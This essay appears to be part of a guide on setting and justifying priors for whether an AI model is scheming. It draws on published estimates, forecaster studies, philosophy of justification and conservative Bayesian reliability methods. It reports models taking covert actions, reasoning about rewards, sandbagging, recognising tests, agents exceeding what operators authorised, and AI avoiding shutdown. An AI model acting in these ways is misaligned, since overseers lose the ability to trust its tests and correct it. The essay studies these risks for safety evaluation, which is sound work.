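Some measurements already exist for the second class. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that o3 took covert actions in 13% of a varied set of tests, and o4-mini in 8.7%. After training against covert actions, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. These are not rates of scheming, because a model with no long-term goal can also take covert actions. An evaluator who used them that way would also have to choose between 13% and 0.4% for nearly the same model. OpenAI warns that the training may have made the models better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

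The first class seems the most promising because a rate measured in weaker models could replace the guess for G, the condition with the weakest evidence.

### What the published estimates refer to

Someone without time to build a prior might borrow an expert's. Three published estimates of the probability of scheming are between 15% and 25%, but they refer to different things.

| Estimate | AI system | What it takes as given | Probability of scheming |
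|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2023 | A model somewhat better than humans, trained on human-like text and then with human feedback on long, varied, real-world tasks | The model pursues goals coherently and understands its situation | About 25% |
| Greenblatt, January 2025 | The first AIs that could make top human experts obsolete | Someone builds such AIs | About 25% |
| *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, late 2025 | The first AIs that could make alignment research ten times faster | Someone builds such AIs, and developers take the precautions they are likely to take | About 15%, down from a remembered 25% |

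Carlsmith also assumes that AI development resembles that of 2023, and that developers lack strong tools for reading a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Someone could accept his estimate and still put the probability of scheming at 15% for AI systems in general, if they thought only 60% of systems would meet his conditions and the rest would never scheme.

Greenblatt published his figure along with how he expected evidence to change it. Readers can check whether those expected changes satisfy conservation of expected evidence. For example, if someone starts at 25% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of finding evidence that would raise her estimate to 60%, she must expect it to fall to about 16% if that evidence doesn't appear.

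#### From 25% to 15%

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a rare case of a published estimate changing in response to a specific development. Its author starts from DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. R1 can plan, has learned a lot about how developers train AI, and sometimes cheats to get a reward. In 2022, the author would have thought a model with these abilities might well scheme. But R1's written reasoning in ordinary training environments showed no trace of scheming, and neither did that of R1-Zero, an earlier version whose training put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless.

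The post gives several explanations that could also apply to more capable models. Nearly all of R1's knowledge comes from predicting text, most of it written by people. A few megabytes of examples, far less than the size of the base model's parameters, are enough to teach that model R1's style of reasoning. R1's reasoning therefore stays close to how people reason, and people who work hard on a maths problem rarely do so as part of a secret plan. R1 also uses the same parameters for its reasoning and its final answers, so training it to be pleasant in one should make it more pleasant in the other. The model also usually can't predict exactly how its work will be graded, so learning to do the task well is often easier than working out what the graders want.

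Moving from 25% to 15% takes evidence with a modest likelihood ratio of about 1.9 to 1 against scheming. The author says that 15% is still high and supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

In the comments, a researcher who had worked on a study of OpenAI's models disputed the central observation. Late in training, one of those models had reasoned explicitly and at length about what its reward might be, in many different environments. Its reasoning had also become harder to read as training went on. The author replied that these environments pushed the model towards such behaviour, and narrowed the claim to ordinary training environments. The researcher didn't think this distinction mattered much, since developers would use environments of the disputed kind to train a model to be aligned. The study also made no claims about OpenAI's ordinary training environments, so a lack of reports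 from them wasn't evidence that the behaviour hadn't occurred there.

The researcher also offered a different explanation, that R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals. Developers rarely trained models on long tasks, but many were working on doing so. If this explanation is right, we would expect R1's clean reasoning whether or not later models will scheme, and the likelihood ratio should be closer to 1 than to 1.9. Choosing between the explanations would require checking whether scheming appears as training tasks get longer.

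Other predictions in the post could be tested sooner. For example, the author gives a 70% probability that older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet will be able to identify the subject of at least 99% of the reasoning of models trained in 2025 and 2026, unless developers deliberately obscure it. A failure would weaken the argument that reasoning stays close to human text. All three estimates predate the 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded what their operators had authorised.

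#### How the question affects the answer

Agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The late 2025 post discusses Carlsmith's report at length, so its author's memory of a 25% guess may have been influenced by Carlsmith's number. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's rough guess can become the accepted moderate position, as others start from it and adjust. Nobody has shown that this happened with scheming, but three estimates provide less information when the people making them have read each other's work.

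The format of the question can matter even more. titotal cites a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Percentages may bias people towards answers above 1%, and lottery-style odds towards tiny ones. An evaluator who asks experts for a prior should ask in both formats and have them explain any difference.

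### Forecasters who talked for eight weeks and still disagreed

If experts disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, discussion should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to reduce disagreement through discussion in April and May 2023. The peer-reviewed version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

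The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, and the institute found them through staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

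| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

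Many participants said that even these small changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither side materially changed the other's views.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and they differed far less about the next thousand years than about the period before 2100. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

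The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power.

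Much of the remaining disagreement resembles the choice between building a prior from mechanisms and building one from comparable cases. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments and had a different reference class in mind, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species often drives others extinct. One commenter pointed out that people who predict a break with history will need longer arguments than those who predict that it will continue. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, even if one side needs them more.

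The study can't show how common either view is, because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly. It does show that the prior an evaluator gets from experts depends on which ones they ask and how they combine the answers. For example, the ordinary average of the two final medians is about 10%, and their geometric mean is about 1.5%. The forecasts are also about a catastrophe by 2100, so none of these figures would be a prior for whether a particular model is scheming.

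### Recording a prior

Many of these difficulties are easier to handle if the evaluator writes down more than a number. The example below uses an imaginary model and invented inputs.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | On its release date, the model behaves well in training or testing in order to gain power or pursue a hidden goal later |
| Conditions | This version of the model, with the developer's planned precautions. Doesn't assume that the model pursues goals |
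| Evidence already counted | Everything known about the training method; none of the tests on this model |
| Inputs | U 95%; G given U 35%; I given U and G 45%; some other route, if this one fails, 4% |
| Where they come from | U from published tests of similar models; the others are the evaluator's judgement, made after reading Carlsmith |
| Result | 18% |
| What would change it | Training 50 weaker models in the same way and counting how many acquire an unintended long-term goal |
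| Expected changes | 25% chance that five or more do, which would raise G to 60% and the result to 29%. Otherwise, G falls to 27% and the result to 15% |

The main route contributes 95% × 35% × 45%, or about 15%, and the other routes add 4% of the remaining 85%, for a total of about 18%. The estimates after the experiment's two possible results, weighted by the probability of each result, average to the same 18%, as they should.

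The entry for evidence already counted prevents the evaluator from using the same fact twice, once in the prior and again in a likelihood ratio. The entry for conditions matters most when someone else wants to reuse the estimate. If the developer drops one of its precautions or starts training the model on much longer tasks, the 18% no longer applies, and the reader can see which inputs to revise.

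## Justifying the prior: the regress of reasons

The imaginary evaluator who put the probability of scheming at 18% used 35% as the chance that a model that understands its situation also has a long-term goal. Suppose a board member asks why she chose 35%, and she answers that training on long tasks probably encourages long-term goals. He asks why she thinks so, and she cites experiments on smaller models. He then asks why results from small models should apply to large ones. Each reason she gives is only probable, so he can always ask for the reason behind it.

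Philosophers call this the regress problem. The ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus recorded sceptical arguments about it that scholars usually credit to an earlier Greek, Agrippa. As Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain in *Fading Foundations* (2017), these arguments leave someone in the evaluator's position with three options. She can keep giving reasons forever, stop at a claim she doesn't support, or return to a claim she has already used.

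The sceptics found fault with all three. Nobody can finish an endless list of reasons. If an evaluator has a reason for stopping where she does, she hasn't stopped, and if she has none, she could just as well have stopped somewhere else. A circular argument assumes what it should prove. The sceptics therefore recommended suspending judgement, but this doesn't help an evaluator whose board has to decide whether to release a model.

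In the eighteenth century, David Hume gave the problem a probabilistic form. Someone reaches a probable conclusion, then remembers that her judgement sometimes fails, which gives her a new doubt. Her estimate of how often it fails is also only probable, so she has to add another doubt, and so on. Hume thought each doubt must weaken the original conclusion until nothing remained of it. If she is 90% sure at every level and multiplies these figures, ten levels leave her with 35% confidence and fifty with 0.5%.

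This can't be right. The same argument would reduce the probability that a model is scheming to zero and the probability that it isn't scheming to zero, but these two probabilities have to add up to one. The mistake is to ignore the chance that a claim is true even though the reason for it is false. If small models turn out to be a bad guide to large ones, large models might still have long-term goals. For a claim q and a reason A, the full calculation is

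P(q) = P(q | A) × P(A) + P(q | not A) × P(not A)

Hume's argument leaves out the second half. So doubts about her reasons should change the evaluator's estimate, but they needn't push it towards zero.

### A prior over priors

A statistician who can't choose between several priors can use a hyperprior, which gives each of them a probability. Suppose that the evaluator thinks the right prior for scheming is either 1% or 40%, and is equally confident in both. Her probability of scheming is then

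0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%

For a single yes-or-no hypothesis, only this average matters. She should accept the same bets as a colleague who says 20.5%, or one who hesitates between 20% and 21%. All three should also respond the same way to new evidence about the model. If the model passes a test that an aligned model is three times as likely to pass as a schemer, they should all move to 7.9%.

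The board member can still ask why she gave the two priors equal weight. If she isn't sure about that either, she can add another level. Suppose she thinks the weight on the 40% prior should be either 50% or 10%, and is equally confident in both. The average weight is then 30%, which lowers her probability of scheming to 12.7%. Each extra level produces a new average but relies on new weights, and he can ask her to justify those too. The statistician Leonard Savage considered this endless hierarchy a good reason to avoid probabilities of probabilities.

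The averaging assumes that if she learned the right prior was 40%, she would give scheming a probability of 40%. The philosopher David Miller argued in 1966 that this sort of assumption leads to absurdity. If it holds for every value, he reasoned, we can replace 40% with "the probability that the model isn't scheming" and prove that the probability of scheming is always one half. Brian Skyrms replied that Miller can't make this substitution, because 40% is a fixed number, whereas the probability that the model isn't scheming depends on which prior is right. Atkinson and Peijnenburg side with Skyrms. Probabilities of probabilities are consistent, but they don't provide a reason for the weights.

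#### What the extra level adds

A hyperprior does make a difference when the evaluator can learn from other cases. Suppose the 1% and the 40% are two possible rates at which a developer's training process produces schemers, while a colleague is certain that the rate is 20.5%. Someone then invents a reliable test for schemers and uses it on other models from the same process. The table shows how likely the evaluator and the colleague would then each think it is that the original model is scheming.

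| Results for other models | Colleague, certain the rate is 20.5% | Evaluator, unsure between 1% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| One schemer | 20.5% | 39% |
| One model that isn't a schemer | 20.5% | 16% |
| Ten models that aren't schemers | 20.5% | 1.3% |

The evaluator and her colleague start with the same probability, but she learns quickly from other models, while her colleague doesn't learn from them at all. The hyperprior represents this difference, which a single probability can't show.

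Without the instrument, the difference has no effect. If every model passes every test whether or not it is scheming, the two rates keep their equal weights and both people's estimates stay at 20.5%. The hyperprior is still worth writing down because it shows how much a better instrument could change the estimate.

### The humble cosmologist

People sometimes choose a very wide hyperprior to show how little they know. This can produce a much higher probability than they intended. titotal (2024) gives an example in a draft post, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*. A journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our world is a simulation whose makers will shut it down. When she insists on numbers, he says that he can't even guess the order of magnitude, and gives a 1% chance to each factor of ten between 1 in 10^100 and 1. His median is 1 in 10^50, but the journalist takes the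 mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist puts the chance of shutdown at 1 in 230.

Her arithmetic is correct. If the cosmologist's uncertainty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about nine tenths of the average comes from the top slice, where the risk is between 10% and 100%. He included this slice only to be thorough, but by giving it a probability of 1%, he claimed a 1% chance that the risk is at least 10%, which is a strong claim to make about something he has no evidence for.

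The average also depends on the lowest value he includes. If he gives equal weight to every factor of ten down to that value, the average changes as follows.

| Lowest value | Average |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10^10 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 10^100 | 0.43% |
| 1 in 10^1,000 | 0.043% |

He has no reason to prefer any of these lowest values, and as one commenter noted, the average approaches zero as the lowest value does. The average of his distribution comes from two arbitrary choices, the weight of the top slice and the lowest value, even though the distribution appears to admit ignorance.

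An evaluator could easily do the same with scheming. If she gives equal weight to each factor of ten between a probability of 1 in a million and certainty, her median is 1 in 1,000, but her average is 7.2%. Someone who heard only the average would assume she had found a reason to worry.

titotal doesn't claim to have a solution, and worries that averaging exaggerates the importance of hypotheses that are hard to disprove. Reporting the median instead would hide the risk in the top slice even when there were good reasons to believe in it, much as the geometric mean did in Bates's survey. It would be better to ask the cosmologist about the top slice directly, and for him to lower its weight if he doesn't believe in it.

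Another commenter suggested reporting the cosmologist's view as a 1% chance that we live in a world where the risk is high. A reader would then see that the next step is to find out whether we do, rather than to prepare for a shutdown. This advice is useful for estimating the risk of scheming to the extent that research can distinguish the high-risk cases from the others.

### An endless chain of reasons

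Hyperpriors leave the evaluator with weights she can't support. She might instead accept that her reasons have no end, and ask whether that matters.

Like Hume, C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell thought in the twentieth century that an endless series of multiplications would reduce a probability to zero, and they argued that probabilities must therefore rest on something certain. Hans Reichenbach pointed out to Russell in 1949 that he had left out half of the formula, and Russell agreed. Lewis doubted that the correction would help, and challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless series could settle on anything other than zero. Reichenbach apparently hadn't answered by the time he died in 1953.

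Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof. One of their examples answers Nicholas Rescher, who argued that we would know effectively nothing about a claim if all we could say was that it's 0.9 probable that it's 0.9 probable, and so on without end. They reply that this description is incomplete, because it doesn't include the probability of each claim if the next one is false. Suppose that this is 0.3. If r is the probability of the next claim in the chain, the probability of the claim it supports is

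0.9 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.6 × r

We can replace r with the same expression for the claim after that, and keep going. The probability of the top claim becomes

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6² + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75

If each claim in a chain of reasons has probability α when the next claim is true and β when it is false, the probability of the top claim tends to β / (1 − α + β) as the chain gets longer.

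If a chain stops, the result also depends on its last claim, the ground. The table compares a ground that is certainly false with one that is certainly true.

| Steps from the ground to the top claim | Top claim if the ground is false | Top claim if the ground is true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.840 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.006 |

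Each step multiplies the influence of the ground by 0.6, so after ten steps the ground can shift the probability of the top claim by at most 0.6^10, or about 0.006. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". It involves no new data, unlike the loss of a prior's influence as data accumulate.

How quickly the ground fades depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities. In another of their examples, a bacterium has a trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she didn't. The difference is 0.95, so whether an ancestor ten generations back had the trait can still change the probability by 0.60. If each claim is true exactly when the next one is, the ground never fades. Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that it fades completely unless the links approach this equivalence quickly enough as the chain gets longer.

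This gives the evaluator a partial answer to Agrippa. She doesn't have to complete an endless chain of reasons, and stopping needn't be arbitrary. Suppose she has given ten reasons, and each claim in the chain has probability 0.9 if the reason for it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Any further reasons can change her answer by less than one percentage point, so she can reasonably stop there.

#### The links need support too

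An untestable prior is no safer in such a chain, because the conditional probabilities, rather than the ground, now determine the whole result. Suppose a colleague accepts the evaluator's chain of claims but replaces her conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.6 and 0.1. The probability of his top claim tends to 0.1 / (1 − 0.6 + 0.1), or 0.2, whereas hers tends to 0.75. They still disagree, even though neither result depends on a distant foundation.

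Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss a similar objection, that anyone could invent one endless chain in favour of a claim and another against it. They reply that people making claims about the real world can't choose the conditional probabilities freely. Researchers can breed bacteria, count how many inherit the trait, and get 0.99 and 0.04 from the counts. The reply works well for bacteria, but nobody has counted how often capable models acquire hidden goals when a given reason for expecting them is true and when it is false, so an evaluator still has little to constrain her choice of numbers.

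She could defend each link with a further chain of reasons, turning the chain into a network. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that foundations fade in networks as well, but every new chain has its own conditional probabilities, which also need support. They don't claim to have refuted the sceptic. They treat this kind of probabilistic support as necessary for justifying a belief and leave open what else is needed.

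Writing out the chain of reasons is still useful because researchers may be able to test some of them. For example, they could measure how often a goal visible in a small model's ordinary behaviour also appears in a larger model trained in the same way. The evaluator's claim that small models are a good guide would then rest partly on measurement, though she would still have to judge whether hidden goals carry over as visible ones do.

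### Answering someone with a different prior

Suppose the evaluator puts the probability of scheming at 30% and a colleague puts it at 1%. They have read the same research and agree that the model's clean tests have a likelihood ratio of 1. Whether she can tell him he is wrong depends on what conditions she thinks a prior must meet.

#### Subjective Bayesians

Subjective Bayesians require only that a person's probabilities be coherent, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who helped found this school, held that a probability judgement expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false.

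The best-known argument for coherence concerns bets. Someone who gives 70% to "this model is scheming" and 50% to "this model isn't scheming" should be willing to pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it is, and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it isn't. She would spend $120 and get back $100 either way. A coherent person can give scheming a probability of 1% or 30% without being open to this kind of argument. Subjective Bayesians can also say that they openly accept the regress. Reasons run out somewhere, and the formal rules meant to supply a prior at that point fail for a hidden goal that leaves no trace in the data.

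On this view, the evaluator can check whether her colleague's 1% fits his other beliefs. Suppose he accepts the probabilities of 95%, 35% and 45% for the three conditions for scheming that went into the earlier estimate of 18%. Together they imply at least 15%, so he has to change something. But if he lowers the third probability to 3%, his 1% fits his other beliefs, and she can't call him mistaken. She also couldn't call a person mistaken for being almost certain that every pocket calculator was scheming, as long as that person's beliefs were coherent, though most people would want to say that this was an error.

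#### Objective Bayesians

Objective Bayesians think that evidence and formal constraints fix the prior, or nearly fix it. Their strongest cases are those in which someone is coherent but clearly unreasonable. In the sandbagging game, an auditor who knew that two of the five shuffled models were sandbagging should have given each model a 40% chance of being one of them. Someone who gave the third model 90% because he liked the number three could be coherent, but he would have no good reason for singling out that model. Objective Bayesians add that people use these probabilities to make decisions that affect others, who are entitled to more than a report of someone's attitude.

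The evaluator can now criticise her colleague for ignoring evidence. If researchers trained 50 weaker models in the same way and 20 acquired unintended long-term goals, he couldn't keep the probability of such a goal at 2% without explaining why the larger model should be so different. This is an advantage over checking for coherence, and it applies to every input that someone has measured.

She needs a formal rule for the remaining inputs, and he can ask why he should accept that rule rather than another. So she can show that some of his reasons are bad, but she can't derive 30% from evidence and logic alone.

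#### Examining one's judgement with itself

Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) begins by asking why we expect the sun to rise tomorrow. We can appeal to past sunrises or to simple physical laws, but then someone can ask why the future should resemble the past, or why simple theories should be more reliable. Yudkowsky admits that Bayesian updating doesn't settle this, because what people learn from an observation depends on their priors. For example, drawing three red and six white balls from an urn can make red either less or more likely on the next draw, depending on what we believe about how the urn was filled. If its maker picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and used it as each ball's chance of being red, the chance that the next ball is red falls from 1/2 to 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and the drawn balls stay out, the chance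 rises from 1/2 to 7/11.

Yudkowsky goes on to imagine minds that think a method is less likely to work the more often it has worked before. When someone points out that their way of thinking always fails, they take this as a reason to keep using it. No argument is guaranteed to persuade such minds, just as none will persuade a rock. He concludes that nobody can justify their beliefs from nothing. People have to examine their judgement using the judgement they already have, change whatever looks wrong, and examine it again with the improved version. They can question any assumption, including the ones they rely on while questioning.

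This resembles the circular option in Agrippa's list, and Yudkowsky accepts that justifications may form loops. He separates good loops from bad ones by asking how a belief could have come to match the world. For example, a sheet of paper might say that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The two sentences support each other, but nothing connects them to helium. Our trust in past experience also supports itself, but natural selection plausibly explains why it works, since animals whose expectations kept failing would have been eliminated.

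The account is much weaker for scheming. Experience has corrected people's expectations about falling rocks and, to some extent, about other people's lies, but not yet about how often capable AI models scheme. Yudkowsky's test therefore gives the evaluator more reason to trust her judgement about how training works than her immediate sense that 30% sounds right. He also admits that people attached to a circular argument will call it a reflective loop, and he offers common sense rather than a formal criterion for telling the two apart.

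This approach does let her usefully ask her colleague whether he would have arrived at a different number if schemers were ten times as common as he believes. If he would have said 1% anyway, because scheming sounds like science fiction to him, he has reason by his own standards to distrust his estimate. She should ask herself the same question. If she reached 30% mainly by starting from published estimates near 25%, she might well have reached it however rare schemers were. If both estimates fail this test, she and her colleague should be less confident in them, but they still wouldn't know what numbers to use instead.

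## Working with a range of priors instead of one

An evaluator who can't justify choosing a prior of 30% over one of 1% can use the set of all priors she can't rule out, update each one separately, and report the lowest and highest results. Philosophers call this approach imprecise probability.

Suppose her priors for scheming run from 1% to 30%, and an audit of the model has found nothing. She thinks a schemer is at least half as likely as an aligned model to pass such an audit, and at most equally likely, so the likelihood ratio for scheming is between 0.5 and 1. The posterior rises with both the prior and the ratio, so she only has to calculate the lowest and highest cases. With a prior of 1% and a ratio of 0.5, the odds go from 1:99 to 1:198, a probability of about 0.5%. With a prior of 30% and a ratio of 1, the probability stays at 30%. She reports a range of 0.5% to 30%.

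Ten independent audits like this one would lower the bottom of the range to about 0.001% but leave the top at 30%, because all ten might be useless against a schemer. If she could show that each audit had a ratio of at most 0.9, the top would fall to 13%. So to lower the top, she needs to show that the audits have some value before she runs more of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares two coins to explain why someone might prefer a range. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. Someone who must give a single number will probably say 50% for both, although she has evidence about only one. With a set of priors, she can say 50% for the first coin and 0 to 100% for the second. A defender of single numbers can reply that a hyperprior already captures this difference, but the hyperprior doesn't explain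 why many people would rather bet on the first coin now.

Ranges can also come from exact judgements. Suppose the evaluator is 70% sure that a model has a long-term goal and 60% sure that it can recognise her tests, but has no idea how the two are related. The probability that both are true is then between 30% and 60%. Multiplying the two numbers gives 42%, which is correct only if the goal and the ability are independent, and she has no reason to assume that.

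### Bounds from the data alone

The economist Charles Manski developed a way to report what data establish without using a prior at all. For the HIV survey with missing results, it starts from

P(positive) = P(positive | result known) × P(result known) + P(positive | result missing) × P(result missing)

The survey supplies every term except P(positive | result missing), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Using those two extremes gives the earlier range of 6.6% to 11.2%, whose width equals the share of missing results. If we assume that people with missing results were at least as likely to be positive as people with known results, the lower bound rises to 6.9%.

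The same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose auditors find hidden goals in 4% of a developer's models and never report one by mistake. If we assume nothing about how many they miss, the true share of models with hidden goals is between 4% and 100%. In AuditBench, detection rates ranged from 22.2% for the hardest group to 86.6% for the easiest. If the auditors' detection rate is in that range, the true share is between 4.6% and 18%. Nearly all of this narrowing comes from assuming that real hidden goals are about as easy to find as planted ones.

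Sampling error makes the ends of such a range uncertain too. A Bayesian can deal with this by putting a prior only on quantities that the data identify. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, do this for economic models in which many values of the quantity of interest fit the same data. They update a prior on the probabilities of observable choices, then calculate the range of values consistent with each plausible set of probabilities.

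For the HIV survey, the prior would cover the shares of positive, negative and missing results. If all combinations of shares start out equally likely, the bottom of the range is about 6.7% and the top about 11.4%, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points. A survey a hundred times larger would cut these standard deviations to about a tenth of a point but would not close the gap between the ends. Tamer and Walker prove that, under certain conditions, the prior's influence on the range disappears as data accumulate. Two people with different priors would therefore come to agree on the range, even if they never agreed on where the true value lies within it.

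Manski's approach gives a range of 0 to 100% for a single model that has passed every test but might be a schemer that recognises them all. To narrow that range, the evaluator needs at least a partial prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers often have good grounds for part of a prior but not for all of it. An engineer might be confident that a shutdown system rarely fails, because its makers built it carefully, without being able to say how likely each possible failure rate is. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), an alternative to uniform and Jeffreys priors, she looks for the worst prior consistent with the part she can defend.

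*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a robot in some unsafe state has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The assessor has to find the one that gives the highest expected failure rate after the robot has run without failing.

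Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and it then passes 1,000 tests. For any prior F over the failure rate x, the expected rate after the tests is

E(x | clean) = ∫ x (1 − x)^1000 dF(x) / ∫ (1 − x)^1000 dF(x)

The worst prior puts the 90% at a single rate and the other 10% at a single higher rate. The 90% goes at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate that the assessor's statement allows. The 10% involves a trade-off. A higher failure rate would do more damage, but a system that failed often would probably have failed one of the tests. The worst compromise is a rate of about 0.00114, or 1 in 880. A system with that rate has a 32% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, compared with 90% for one that fails once in 10,000 uses. The result is

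(0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.00114 × 0.320) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.320) ≈ 0.00014

or about 1.4 in 10,000. The table shows how this figure changes with more tests, and what happens if the assessor is instead 90% confident that the system never fails.

| Clean tests | Worst expected failures per 10,000 uses, if 90% confident of at most 1 in 10,000 | The same, if 90% confident of no failures at all |
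|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 0.039 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

The first hundred tests make a large difference under either statement. After that, the middle column levels off at 1 in 10,000, because the assessor's statement doesn't make that rate less plausible than a lower one. The last column keeps falling, but few systems justify such confidence. An engineer might defend it for simple software that she has formally verified.

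#### The cost of a smooth curve

After the same 1,000 clean tests, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave expected failure rates of 10 and 5 in 10,000. CBI gives a lower figure here because the assessor put a 90% probability on rates below 1 in 10,000 before testing, whereas a uniform prior puts only 0.01% on them.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make a fairer comparison. They divide the possible failure rates into three intervals, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and give each interval the probability that a uniform prior would. Being 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands then takes 4,602 tests without a failure under the uniform prior, and 46,861 under the worst prior that gives the three intervals the same probabilities. The two priors differ only in how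 they spread probability within each interval, so someone who wants to stop at 4,602 tests has to justify the uniform prior's even spread.

Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is conservative only with respect to a particular question. The worst prior for the expected failure rate may not be the worst for the probability of surviving the next 46 demands, so an assessor can't reuse one prior for every question. A vague statement about the prior can also make the answer useless. If the assessor divides the possible rates into only two intervals and the software fails once, the worst-case probability that it will handle future demands is zero, however many it has already handled.

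#### Cars and neural networks

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies CBI to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a developer aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe.

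If the developer is already 90% confident that it has met its target, it starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs a likelihood ratio of 2.1 to reach 19 to 1. In the worst case, cars that met the target only just did so, and cars that missed it are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. The developer then needs 69 million miles without a fatality. If it starts only 10% confident, it needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million fatality-free miles in the same worst case. A RAND Corporation study that used no prior put the requirement at 275 million miles, the distance at which cars as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of no fatalities.

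Prior confidence can reduce the test driving needed by hundreds of millions of miles, and the assessor has to explain where that confidence came from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest looking at similar systems that engineers verified in a similar way, and asking what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. A self-driving car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a stop, and engineers have a long record with systems like that, but nobody has such a record for hidden goals.

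For neural networks, the safety framework by Zhao and colleagues bases the partial prior on how developers built and checked the network. It splits the network's error rate into three parts. The first comes from ambiguity in the task, as when people disagree about how to label an image. The second comes from a network design that can't represent the best solution, and the third from training that fails to find the best solution the design allows. Good engineering can reduce the second and third parts, so evidence of it can support a statement such as "I am 80% confident that both are zero".

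The framework assumes that failures on different tests are independent. Its developers said in 2020 that they believed this assumption makes a negligible difference when failures are rare, though they wanted more research. Salako and Muhammad cite later work in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

### When the tests can't reach the defect

Like the earlier calculations with uniform and Jeffreys priors, CBI assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a probability c that the model has a defect concealed from every test she can currently run, such as a hidden goal in a model that recognises them all. Let L be the probability that a model without such a defect passes all the tests. After a clean record,

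P(concealed defect | clean) = c / ( c + (1 − c) × L )

L is at most 1, so the result is at least c. If c is 5%, no number of clean tests will bring the probability of a concealed defect below 5%.

In the earlier example, a system without a concealed defect had about an 85% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the probability of a concealed defect rises slightly, to 5.9%. If such a defect causes a failure in 1 in 100 real uses, the expected failure rate in use is about 7 in 10,000, five times the assessor's earlier figure. Further clean tests can't bring this rate below 5 in 10,000.

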